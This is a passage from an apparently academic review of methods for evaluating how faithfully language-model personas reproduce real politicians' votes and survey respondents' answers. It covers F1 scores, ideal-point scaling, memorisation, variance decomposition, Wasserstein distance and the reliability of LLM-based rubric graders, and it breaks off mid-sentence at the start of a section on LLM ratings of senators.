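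Members voted in favour 77% of the time, so a model that always did the same would be right on most votes. Kreutner and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which they calculated for each of the three options:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For votes against, precision is the share of the model's votes against that were correct, and recall is the share of the members' votes against that the model reproduced. The weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three options, weighted by how often members chose each one. Always voting in favour has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 for that option, which gives an F1 of 0.87. The other two options score zero, so the weighted F1 is about 0.87 × 0.77, or 0.67 (the exact figure was 0.666). The best simulation, in which Llama 3.1 70B received the list of facts and reasoned before voting, scored 0.793.

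That simulation produced too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. It did best for centre-left, liberal and green groups and worst for groups at the far left and on the right. The excess of votes in favour may come partly from the model's default behaviour, since without a persona it supported all but four of the 47 proposals. The speeches may also have contributed, because about two thirds of them supported the proposal. When the researchers replaced them with generated speeches taking the opposite side, the excess disappeared. Personas from the political edges of the Parliament changed their votes much more than centrist ones did. This suggests that they represented their targets' positions less robustly, although the speeches were also the model's only description of the proposal, so reversing them may have changed what the proposal appeared to be.

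Most of the improvement over guessing came from knowing the member's party. In a test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted F1 was 0.681 with the name alone, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the facts. The best result is therefore good evidence that a language model can imitate parties, but much weaker evidence that it can imitate individual members, who differ from their parties only on the few votes where they rebel.

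### What scaling the votes would add

Kreutner and colleagues did not estimate ideal points. They could do so with fixed calibration, using the members' real votes to estimate the item parameters.

A low F1 for a far-right group shows that its personas made many errors, but not which way the errors moved them on the left-right scale. Voting in favour too often would probably move personas at both ends towards the coalition in the middle. The simulated Parliament could then have the correct average position but be much less divided than the real one. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, and scaling the simulated votes would test it.

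Scaling would also make the size of the errors easier to interpret. An analyst could compare the gap between a persona and its target with the gap between two neighbouring groups, or check whether the personas of a party's rebels are on the correct side of its loyalists. An analyst can't make either comparison from a weighted F1 of 0.793.

The standard ideal point model would be a poor choice here, because members at opposite ends of the Parliament often vote against the same proposals. An unfolding model would suit these votes better. Precision would also be limited. In the earlier example, the gap between two positions had a standard error of about a third of a unit with 50 well-chosen items, whereas many of these 47 votes were lopsided. Averaging over a group's members would reduce random errors, but all the personas read the same speeches, so any misunderstanding they share would remain.

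Nobody appears to have published this analysis for persona models of legislators. Aldahoul and colleagues put language models and members of Congress on one map, but their models were not imitating particular members.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and estimated how much each would like 150 policy outcomes. It then used principal components analysis to map these estimates alongside those for default language models. The first axis clearly separated left from right, and the default models clustered together. But the paper used the simulated politicians as reference points and did not report comparing their positions with the real politicians' votes. If Llama exaggerated the differences between politicians, the default models would look closer together than they should. For the politicians who have served in Congress,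 one could check the simulations by comparing the politicians' order on the map with their order on a scale based on roll-call votes.

### When the model remembers the votes

A politician's votes may appear in a language model's training data. The persona could then reproduce those votes without capturing the politician's general positions, and its score would be a poor guide to how closely it would match the politician's votes on new bills.

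Memorisation would also distort an ideal point estimate. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint of zero. The target is at 1 and says yes to 88% of items. Without memorisation, the persona answers like someone at zero and says yes to half. If the model has memorised the target's votes on half the items, the persona will say yes to 69% overall, and the analyst will place it at 0.40. The estimated gap is then 0.60, although the actual gap is zero on the memorised items and 1 on the rest.

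Kreutner and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing Llama models whose training data ended before the first of the 47 votes, although that data could have covered similar proposals. They also used Qwen 2.5 models, whose developer had not disclosed a cutoff date. The test with names alone is also reassuring, because the model scored only slightly above the 0.666 baseline and its reasoning named the correct European group at least once for just 150 of 653 members. But this test used the 8-billion-parameter model, and the larger one may have memorized more. Repeating the study with a current model would require newer votes, because its training data probably includes reports of the 2024 ones.

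Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, tested whether the model relied on memory by changing the names. They simulated 432 members of the U.S. House, giving the model each member's background, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. Simulated party leaders and other influential members voted first, and the rest saw their choices. With GPT-4o mini, the system predicted 91.8% of later votes correctly. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers reduced this to 90.8%, and swapping the names of members with different views reduced it to 90.1%. Removing the past votes lowered accuracy much more, to 83.4%.

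The model was therefore relying mostly on the profile, not the name. Memory could still have helped, because a detailed profile may identify a member without a name, and a model may recognise a bill from its content and recall how each party voted. Some of the background also came from Wikipedia pages collected in March 2024, after many of the votes. Testing the same profiles on invented bills would rule out both problems, but there would be no real votes for comparison, so the members would have to agree to answer too.

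Li and colleagues also report that their system beat a variant of the ideal point model, which predicted 80.9% of votes correctly. That variant has to infer a new bill's position from its wording. A fidelity study would use ideal points to summarize votes already cast, and the variant's lower accuracy doesn't show that they do this poorly.

### Fourteen thousand Europeans and their copies

Memorised answers are much less of a concern with anonymous survey respondents. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 persona models from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: the respondent's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much it mattered to them to follow rules or care for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini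 then answered 15 questions that the real person had also answered, on subjects including trust, immigration, redistribution and religion.

Across people, the personas' answers correlated with those of the matched person at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression on the same 31 attributes reached 0.44. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions, but the comparison shows that the profiles contained information the language models didn't use well.

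To find out what the models did with the profiles, Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in answers the 31 attributes could predict. They expressed it in human units:

explained variance = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

R² is the share of a source's own variation that the attributes predict, measured on respondents left out of the fitting. The last row of the table describes a model that always gives the average answer of people with the same profile, which is the best possible prediction from the profile alone. That row is not from the study.

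| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |
| Best prediction from the profile | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |

A realistic sample of people would look like the first row, and a good predictor of individuals would look like the last. The language models match neither, because they leave out most of the variation among people with the same profile and exaggerate the differences between profiles by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. Checking for low total variance would not have revealed the exaggeration, since Gemini's total is close to the human total.

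The models seem to give too much weight to attributes that sound relevant to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for people, for whom country of residence mattered more. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile explained 1.22 units of variance in both models' answers and 0.23 in people's. A scale built from questions like this one would place rule-followers and free spirits much too far apart.

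The models' average answers also differed from real people's, by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini on a typical question. Some of these shifts fit the usual lean to the left, such as more support for redistribution and less for obedience, but others don't. Gemini's personas were less positive than real people about whether immigrants improve the country, while GPT-5-mini's were much more positive. No single shift along a left-right scale would correct both models on every question.

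The models' answers also had a simpler structure than people's. The participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had found a similar simplification when they put a whole questionnaire in one prompt, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Suchecki and Florès asked every question in a separate conversation, so that can't explain their result. A more likely reason is that the models apply the same few values to many questions.

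Asking the model the same questions repeatedly didn't restore the variety missing from its answers. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. Withholding the three most influential attributes for each question didn't help either. On average, it made the answers more concentrated on a single option, even though the model had less information about each persona.

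Random errors make people's answers harder to predict, which accounts for some of the gap between the explained variances. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini. The larger limitation is that the profile didn't include party or ideology, and the prompt described each person as a "consumer", which is an odd way to introduce political questions.

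### What richer profiles add

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested in 19 preregistered studies had far richer profiles, but the correlation across people was still only about 0.20. It was 0.145 with just 14 demographic facts and 0.08 with no personal information. Twins given the full profiles were not clearly more accurate than those given only the demographic facts (0.748 and 0.746). The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, roughly the error expected from asking five to ten people chosen at random.

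Other studies report much higher correlations, partly because they calculate them differently. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one outcome at a time. Another method is to correlate one person's answers with their twin's across questions. Suppose people's average agreement with three statements is 2, 4 and 6 out of 7. If a model gives those averages for everyone, its answers will correlate strongly with almost any individual's across the statements, but it can't distinguish between two people. Only the correlation across people shows whether a persona model has captured anything specific to its target.

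Jia and colleagues built personas from Dutch household panel members' answers before 2023 and tested them on later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 with no information about the person matched 47.8% of answers, and the best persona, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched 53.6%. The distributions of answers improved much more. Their average distance from the human distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that improvement was easy, since a model with no information about the respondents has little basis for varying its answers.

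They also grouped the people by their real answers and the personas by their simulated answers, then compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The index was close to zero for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and profile in this test, and 0.13 for the other. Groupings can be unstable when opinions vary continuously, so this doesn't prove that ideal points would fail as well. But it suggests that a persona's neighbours on a political map may differ from its target's.

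*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictions can be systematically biased and still put people in the right order. If every persona is half a unit too far left, a researcher can estimate the shift from a small human sample and subtract it, but this kind of correction can't fix personas that are in the wrong order. A study should therefore report the average gap between personas and targets separately from the correlation between their positions.

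### The target's own inconsistency

The best-known result in this field is that interview-based persona models reproduce people's survey answers with 85% accuracy. This figure, from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, means that the models matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

In the current version, the corresponding ratio is 87% (69.4/79.5) for interviews and 92% for interviews combined with surveys. These ratios are easy to misread because giving everyone the most common answer already matches 59.3% of answers, or 75% of the retest agreement. Anyone who divides a persona's score by the retest score should do the same for the baseline.

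Dividing by retest agreement makes sense because no persona can predict the random part of a person's answer. But a persona that always gives the person's most likely answer can beat the retest figure, as in the earlier example of someone who says yes nine times out of ten. In general, if a person gives each possible answer with some fixed probability and the two answers are independent, retest agreement, a, is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. The ceiling, p, is the probability of the most likely answer. It follows that:

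a ≤ p ≤ √a

The same limits hold for averages over many questions and people. With a retest agreement of 79.5%, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89.2%. It is at the low end if people are certain about most questions and guess at random on the rest, and higher if they are slightly unsure about everything. Park and colleagues' best persona without study-specific training scored 72.8%, which is therefore between 82% and 92% of the ceiling.

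Retest agreement is an imperfect measure of random error. People who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, while those who change their minds between tests look less consistent. A two-week interval is a compromise between these two problems.

The highest correlation a persona can be expected to reach with people's first set of answers is the square root of the retest correlation. Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on questions with ordered answers, which gives a ceiling of √0.76, or 0.87. Their best persona reached 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by 0.87 gives 0.73, an estimate of how well the persona would correlate with people's answers if those contained no random error. They report 0.74 after also correcting for small differences between repeated runs of the simulation.

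Some failures have causes other than human inconsistency. In the economic games, where interviews and surveys had not improved the predictions, the persona models' errors of 0.27 to 0.29 were larger than the average difference of 0.21 between participants' own choices two weeks apart.

Ideal points are less affected by this problem because random errors partly cancel out when an analyst combines many answers. Suppose Broockman's average correlations, 0.56 for the same question asked twice and 0.13 for different questions, held for 50 questions with the answers all coded in the same political direction. The average of a person's 50 answers would then have a retest correlation of about 0.94. The highest possible correlation between a persona and its target would rise from 0.75 for a single answer to 0.97 for the average, so the target's inconsistency could not explain a correlation well below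 that.

Inconsistency sets a minimum for distances rather than a maximum, so even a perfect copy appeared about a quarter of a unit away in the 50-item example. With that much imprecision, an average distance of 0.3 between personas and targets is almost no evidence of error in the personas. If the targets' positions had a standard error of 0.05, the same distance would indicate a serious error. Testing the targets twice, or splitting a long questionnaire into two matched halves, would show how precise their positions are.

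### Comparing whole populations

Leaving out random variation is right for predicting one person, but it makes a simulated population too uniform. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes one remedy, which draws each simulated respondent's positions on five dimensions from a distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the human one. The model then picks each answer at random according to its estimated probabilities. The positions match by design, so the test is whether the resulting answers to new questions are structured like human answers.

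To compare two populations on an ideal point scale, a researcher can start with the mean and the standard deviation. The Wasserstein distance adds a comparison of the whole distributions. It is the average distance that the members of one population would have to move to reproduce the other, if they moved as efficiently as possible. With one dimension and two groups of equal size, n, the analyst sorts both groups from left to right and averages the gaps between members with the same rank:

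W = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

The table compares five people with two populations of five personas. The first population has the same mean as the people but half the spread. The second has the same spread, but its mean is 0.6 units too far right.

| | Positions | Mean | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.41 | – |
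| Compressed personas | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Shifted personas | −1.4, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6, 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.6 |

For the compressed personas, the gaps are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.6. Comparing means would show no error, because the two populations have the same mean. But if a proposal appeals only to those to the right of 1.5, one person in five supports it and none of the compressed personas do.

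The Wasserstein distance is the same for both persona populations, so it detects a problem without identifying it. A version that uses squared gaps can be separated exactly into parts:

average squared gap = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + difference in shape

For the compressed personas, the average squared gap is 0.5, all from the difference in standard deviations (0.71²). For the shifted personas, it is 0.36, all from the difference in means. The shape term would matter if, for example, the people formed two opposing camps and the personas formed a single cluster in the middle with the same mean and standard deviation.

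Measurement error can make the personas' positions look less compressed than they are. If people's true positions have a standard deviation of 1 and the personas' have 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the estimated positions will have standard deviations of 1.12 and 0.71. The personas will seem to have 63% of the human spread when they have 50%. The analyst should therefore subtract the error variance from each group's estimated variance before comparing their spreads.

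Two samples from the same population also differ by chance. With 100 people in each sample and a true standard deviation of 1, the average Wasserstein distance between them would be about 0.18. A second human sample is therefore the natural benchmark for a model of a population, just as a second interview with the same person is for a model of that person.

Existing studies compare persona models with people on single questions rather than on ideal points. For people in Singapore, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports average errors of 0.60 standard deviations on immigration and 0.33 on moral questions. In Park and colleagues' American sample, combining interviews with surveys closed about half the gap between demographic personas and people, both in average answers and in the Wasserstein distance between answer distributions.

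Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) show in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that a simulated sample can match people's answers to every question and still not represent every kind of person. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their score is the distance within which 95% of people fell, divided by the same distance calculated among the people themselves. A second human sample scores 1.00, and higher scores mean that some kinds of people have no close simulated counterpart.

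All six language models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A baseline that drew each answer independently from the human distribution for that question scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than every model on the same survey. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers so that the distribution for each question matched the human one, the models' scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.23. A statistical model they fitted to the human answers and the correlations between them scored 1.04 and 1.09.

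Some of the language models produced only respondents who were close to typical people, so unusual people had no counterpart. Others, on the survey about voting and parties, produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. An ideal point distribution would probably reveal the first problem as too little spread. It could miss the second, because an implausible set of answers can still average out to an ordinary position. A population study therefore needs to check person fit as much as a study of one persona does.

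Generating more simulated respondents made each person only slightly more likely to have a close match. Even with 10,000 respondents generated for every 100 people, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that ratio scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the survey of social values, which is worse than a second sample of 100 people would have scored.

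## How rubric scores are produced and how reliable they are

Researchers can compute agreement scores and ideal points only from answers that fit into a response matrix. When a persona model answers in free text, they usually use a rubric score instead. The grader is often another language model, because human graders are slow and expensive.

### A description or a record

The meaning of a rubric score depends on what the grader compares the answer with. Suppose the target is a Republican rancher in Texas who earns money from wind turbines on her land and supports subsidies for them. A persona model that knows only her job, state and party says the subsidies should end. A grader who knows only the same three facts will probably find this answer in character, but a grader who has read an interview in which she talks about wind power will mark it wrong. Only the second grade, which is based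 on her own words, is direct evidence of how faithfully the model reproduces her values.

Researchers have mostly tested graders on how well they judge a persona's behaviour against a written description, often because the persona has no real target. Even when a persona is based on a real person, the grader may have only a description to work from. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to condense blog posts into 1,000 profiles, then had persona models act out invented social scenes. Nobody knows what the bloggers would have done in those scenes, so the graders could judge only whether the behaviour suited the profile.

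Grading against a description may also reward exaggeration. Suchecki and Florès found that language models overstated the differences between people with different profiles. A grader who sees only the profile can't detect this exaggeration and may give the highest marks to the most stereotypical answer. Researchers could test this inference by mixing real people's answers with their persona models' answers and grading them all with the same rubric. If the real people scored lower than their persona models, the rubric would be measuring how well an answer fits a stereotype.

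To grade against a record, a researcher would keep some of the target's statements out of the persona's prompt and show them to the grader next to the persona's answers to the same questions. This adds nothing to a count of matching answers when the questions are yes-or-no, but when the answers are longer, the grader can also compare the reasons. A persona of the rancher that supports the subsidies because of climate change matches the rancher's position but not the reason for it, and may get the next question about climate policy wrong.

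### From criteria to a number

The simplest rubric has a single overall grade. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, the grader reads a personality profile, a conversation and a response, then scores the response 1 if it is clearly inconsistent with the profile, 3 if mixed or uncertain, and 5 if clearly consistent.

A checklist breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied what happens when a prompt gives a model a role such as cardiologist. For each task, a language model wrote yes-or-no questions about the response, and a grader answered them. The score for each criterion is:

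score = 1 + 4 × (questions answered yes / questions that apply)

A response that passes six of the eight questions gets a 4. If two of the eight don't apply and the response passes four of the other six, it gets a 3.67. A 4 on this scale is not comparable to a 4 from Li and colleagues' grader, because here it means that the response met three quarters of the requirements, and there it means only that the response was more consistent than inconsistent.

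Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, used weighted items. They tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 4,335 tasks that each bring two values into conflict. Every task has a separate set of items for each value. The grader gives each item 0, 1 or 2, and each of these grades comes with a description of the behaviour that earns it. If w is an item's weight and y its grade, the score for one value on a scale from 0 to 10 is:

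score = 10 × Σwy / (2 × Σw)

Suppose three items have weights of 1, 1 and 2, and the agent gets grades of 2, 1 and 1. The score is 10 × 5/8, or 6.25. The rubric scores both values in the same way, so it doesn't treat either as the correct choice. A rubric for political personas could likewise score left-wing and right-wing commitments separately, which would distinguish someone with strong views of both kinds from someone with no strong views.

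Even the number of possible grades can affect how well graders tell which responses are in character. When Li and colleagues replaced their 5-point scale with a 7-point one, the same graders became noticeably better or worse at this.

### One overall grade or several

Li and colleagues argue that overall grades are unreliable because a fluent, helpful response can hide a mismatch with the persona. They tested this by giving graders groups of responses in which only one fitted the profile. In the easy test, the wrong option paired the response with the opposite profile, such as low openness instead of high. The hard test had two wrong options built from a different trait, such as an outgoing reply in place of a warm one. The grader succeeded if it scored the right option above the others.

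On the hard test, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 44.6% of groups and a small Llama 3.1 model in 3.9%. Llama's rate is far below the 33% expected from picking one of three options at random because the graders could give only whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a tie counted as a failure.

For the easy test, Li and colleagues also report a measure that gives half credit for a tie, so the share of ties is twice the difference between the two measures. Llama tied on 31% of pairs (2 × (70.9 − 55.2)) and GPT-5.4 on 3%.

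Their alternative, called PRISM, scores three aspects of a response separately. Task framing is what the response treats as the purpose of the exchange, interpersonal stance is how it relates to the other speaker, and linguistic style is how it is worded. For each aspect, the grading model chooses between three labels: fits the persona, unclear, or doesn't fit. The PRISM score is the average of the probabilities the model assigns to "fits the persona" for the three aspects. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of 0.6.

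With a small Qwen model as the grader, PRISM succeeded in 68.2% of the hard groups, far more than GPT-5.4 with overall grades. Most of that lead comes from PRISM's finer scale, because it uses probabilities, which almost never tie. When ties get half credit, PRISM with Qwen scores 80.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 78.9%. The improvement for weaker graders is more convincing, since Llama rose from 58% to 76% with half credit for ties. PRISM also needs the grading model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

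Three graduate students used the 5-point rubric on 50 of the hard groups and succeeded in 75% of them. Overall grading can therefore work, though people seem to do it better than language models.

None of PRISM's three aspects measures which side the persona takes. A persona model of a senator could address the right concerns in the senator's manner and wording and still vote differently from the senator on every bill. To measure value fidelity, the rubric would need a separate criterion for the position.

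### What agreement with human graders shows

Researchers usually check a language model grader by having people grade some of the same answers. Ji and colleagues had three people answer 2,443 checklist questions about 100 pairs of responses. Agreement between the language model and each person, measured by Cohen's κ, was between 0.60 and 0.70. Agreement among the people was 0.62, so on average the model agreed with a person about as well as another person would.

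Agreement varied greatly between criteria. For persona embodiment (whether a response reflects the perspective and judgement of the assigned role), the model's scores correlated with each person's at 0.87 to 0.91. For register (whether the tone and vocabulary suit the task and audience), the correlation was only 0.37 to 0.48. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned role gives graders something definite to check embodiment against, whereas register is a matter of taste. The people also disagreed with each other about register, so a better grading model wouldn't fix the low agreement.

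In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists and a language model applied the same rubrics to 100 records of what an agent did. The model gave the same grade as the psychologists on 91.8% of the 1,080 items. In the most common disagreement, the model gave a 2 (full credit) where the psychologists gave a 1 (criterion partly met). The psychologists had instructions to choose the lower grade when in doubt, and the model may have followed that rule less strictly.

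Over-crediting has a small effect on averages but can change an individual score a lot. If every disagreement were of this kind and all items had equal weight, the average score would rise by about 4% of the scale. In the example with three items, however, raising the last grade from 1 to 2 moves the score from 6.25 to 8.75. A persona model that expresses its target's commitments only weakly could then appear to express them fully.

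*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides less evidence. It tested seven language models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. A grader scored each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style and on staying in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. The replies also became more like those of the same model without a persona.

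One of the researchers checked the grader by rating 250 responses, and their overall agreement was κ = 0.65. Only 50 of those responses were of the kind that received the three fidelity scores, and no second person rated them to show how much human graders differ. Li and colleagues tested the same grading model, Selene Mini, which scored 83% on their easy test and 66% on the hard one, with half credit for ties. It can probably detect when a persona has started to talk like a chatbot, but it would be poor at distinguishing two personas with similar characters.

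The fading matters for any measure of value fidelity. If a persona model answers 100 political questions in one conversation, its later answers may drift towards the default model's positions. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this.

High agreement with human graders shows that a language model can apply a rubric much as people do, but not that the target would have given the answer, because none of the graders was the target. Three people and a language model could all agree that a Republican rancher would oppose wind subsidies and be wrong about this particular rancher. Agreement is especially weak evidence when all the graders work from the same description, because they can all make the same guess.

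Dong and colleagues went further than most. For each of 120 tasks, they showed six psychologists two example courses of action, each written to express a different value, without saying which was which. The majority identified the intended value 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the behaviour expresses the value named in the rubric, but the test didn't involve a real person whose values the agent is supposed to share.

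Researchers could test the rubric directly by asking the targets the same questions and checking whether persona answers with high rubric scores match the targets' answers more often than those with low scores. None of these studies did this. If high-scoring answers matched no more often, the rubric would not measure value fidelity, even if the graders agreed closely.

### Severity, halo and bunched scores

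Two graders can rank answers in nearly the same order and still give very different grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most severe model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient one's.

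Severity also changed when a company updated its model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and all five differed in severity, by as much as 133 points. A researcher who graded one persona model in spring and another in autumn could mistake an update to the grader for a difference between the personas. Periodically regrading a fixed set of answers guards against this. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes.

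Repeated grading by the same model makes a score more stable but not more accurate, because the average of many severe grades is still severe. Having people grade a sample and then adjusting the model's grades to match works better. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can correct. In the worst case, wrongful fails fell from 56% to 10%. For persona models, the targets themselves would ideally grade the sample, since otherwise the adjustment only makes the model's grades match those of other outsiders.

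The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression influences the grades for separate criteria. A persona model that captures a politician's favourite phrases might also get high marks for its policy positions, even if they don't match the politician's. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that language models have a stronger halo effect than trained human graders. Grading each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. When the criterion is a political position, a researcher can also show the grader only a summary of the position with the style removed.

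Grades can also bunch together. The 18 language models that Shi and colleagues tested averaged between 3.09 and 3.96. GPT-4.1 scored 3.95 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.96, but GPT-4.1's average varied by about 0.14 between runs, so these scores don't show which is better at playing a persona. The models may really be similar, or the graders may avoid the ends of the scale. Including some deliberately out-of-character answers would help distinguish these explanations, because a good grader should give those answers very low marks.

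Researchers often use several graders to offset the faults of any single one. Shi and colleagues averaged the scores of three language models and had a fourth settle large disagreements. The panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.683, well above two of its members (0.330 and 0.484) but barely above the best, Qwen3-32B (0.669). Qwen3-32B agreed with people more closely than the panel did on four of the eight criteria. It was also one of the models under test, so it helped grade its own performance.

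### Separating the grader from the persona

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each grader is and removes the effect from the scores. It is another IRT model, but where the two-parameter model for votes has a respondent and an item, this one also has a grader:

log(P(grade k + 1) / P(grade k)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring grades. On the right, θ is the respondent's level, here how well the persona's answers meet the rubric. The term δ (delta) is the criterion's difficulty, ρ (rho) is the grader's severity, and τₖ (tau) is the threshold for moving from grade k to the next. A higher θ makes high grades more likely, and higher values of the other three terms make them less likely. Unlike the two-parameter model, this one gives every criterion the same discrimination.

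Suppose a criterion has a difficulty of 0 and is graded 0, 1 or 2. The threshold is −1 for the step from 0 to 1 and 1 for the step from 1 to 2. Persona X has a level of 1 and persona Y has a level of 0. The lenient grader has a severity of −1 and the strict grader has a severity of 1.

When the strict grader marks persona X, θ − δ − ρ is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The log-odds are 0 − (−1) = 1 for the first step and 0 − 1 = −1 for the second. The probabilities of the three grades are then in the ratio 1 : e : 1, or 21%, 58% and 21%. The average grade is therefore 1.00. The same calculation gives the other averages.

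| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Persona X (level 1) | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| Persona Y (level 0) | 1.40 | 0.60 |

If the strict grader marks only persona X and the lenient grader marks only persona Y, persona Y looks better, by 1.40 to 1.00. The analyst can correct this if both graders have marked some of the same answers, because their grades for those answers show how much stricter one grader is. Without shared answers, the analyst can't tell a strict grader from a weak persona. The same bridging problem arises when comparing legislators from different legislatures.

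Like votes, grades alone don't determine the scale's zero point, so they can't show whether graders as a group are too lenient. Sunkavalli used human scores to set the zero point.

The model also assumes that a grader is equally strict with everyone and on every criterion, which isn't always true. Ji and colleagues had four language models grade the same 200 pairs of responses, each pair containing one response with an assigned role and one without. On consistency across a conversation, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the responses with a role about 0.1 points higher, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them at least 0.4 points lower. On a scale of this kind, a grader's overall strictness should roughly cancel out when one of its scores is subtracted from another, so the graders must have applied the criterion differently to the two kinds of response.

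A language model might likewise grade right-wing personas more strictly than left-wing ones, which would be differential item functioning in the grader. An analyst can add a term for each combination of grader and political side, but needs answers of known quality from both sides to estimate it.

Once the many-facet Rasch model has accounted for severity and difficulty, the remaining errors show which answers are hard to grade consistently. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, separately for eight human graders and 17 fairly small language models. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the gaps between the actual grades and those the Rasch model predicted.

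In an analysis limited to the three human experts and the seven larger language models, the two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the remaining errors had a correlation of only 0.09. People and language models therefore broadly agreed about which summaries were good, but had trouble grading different ones. A study that sends human graders only the answers that language models have trouble grading may miss many of the answers on which people would disagree.

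In the full comparison, language models had the most trouble with consistency, which is whether a summary matches the facts in the article. Cong and colleagues classed 75% of these ratings as hard for the language models and 51% as hard for people. Grading a persona model against a target's record is similar because the grader also has to compare an answer with a source. Small language models may therefore be least reliable at the grading that matters most for value fidelity, although larger models may do better.

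### Laboratories' tests of political answers

AI companies use rubrics to check whether their default models treat both political sides fairly. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair with one request from a left-wing perspective and one from a right-wing perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused to answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. Its grader looked for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side.

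These rubrics measure nearly the opposite of value fidelity. A faithful persona of Bernie Sanders should be one-sided and express opinions, so it would score badly. If it scored well, the model would probably be giving its default answers instead of Sanders's.

In Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The models may have agreed more often because they apply the rubric more carefully, or because similar training has given them the same biases, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

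The paired design would be useful for testing graders of persona models. A researcher could write matching answers for a left-wing and a right-wing persona, equally true to their targets' records, and have the grader mark both. If one side regularly got lower marks, the grader would be making that side's personas look less faithful than they are.

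## Ratings and vote-based positions compared

Nobody appears to have scored the same persona models by both rubric and ideal point distance and checked which better shows how closely the models match the target. The closest evidence comes from studies that had language models rate real politicians and compared the ratings with positions calculated from votes.

### Language models as raters of politicians

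Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 which of two U.S. senators was more conservative. They repeated the question for all 5,151 pairs that can be formed from 102 senators, and converted the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model:

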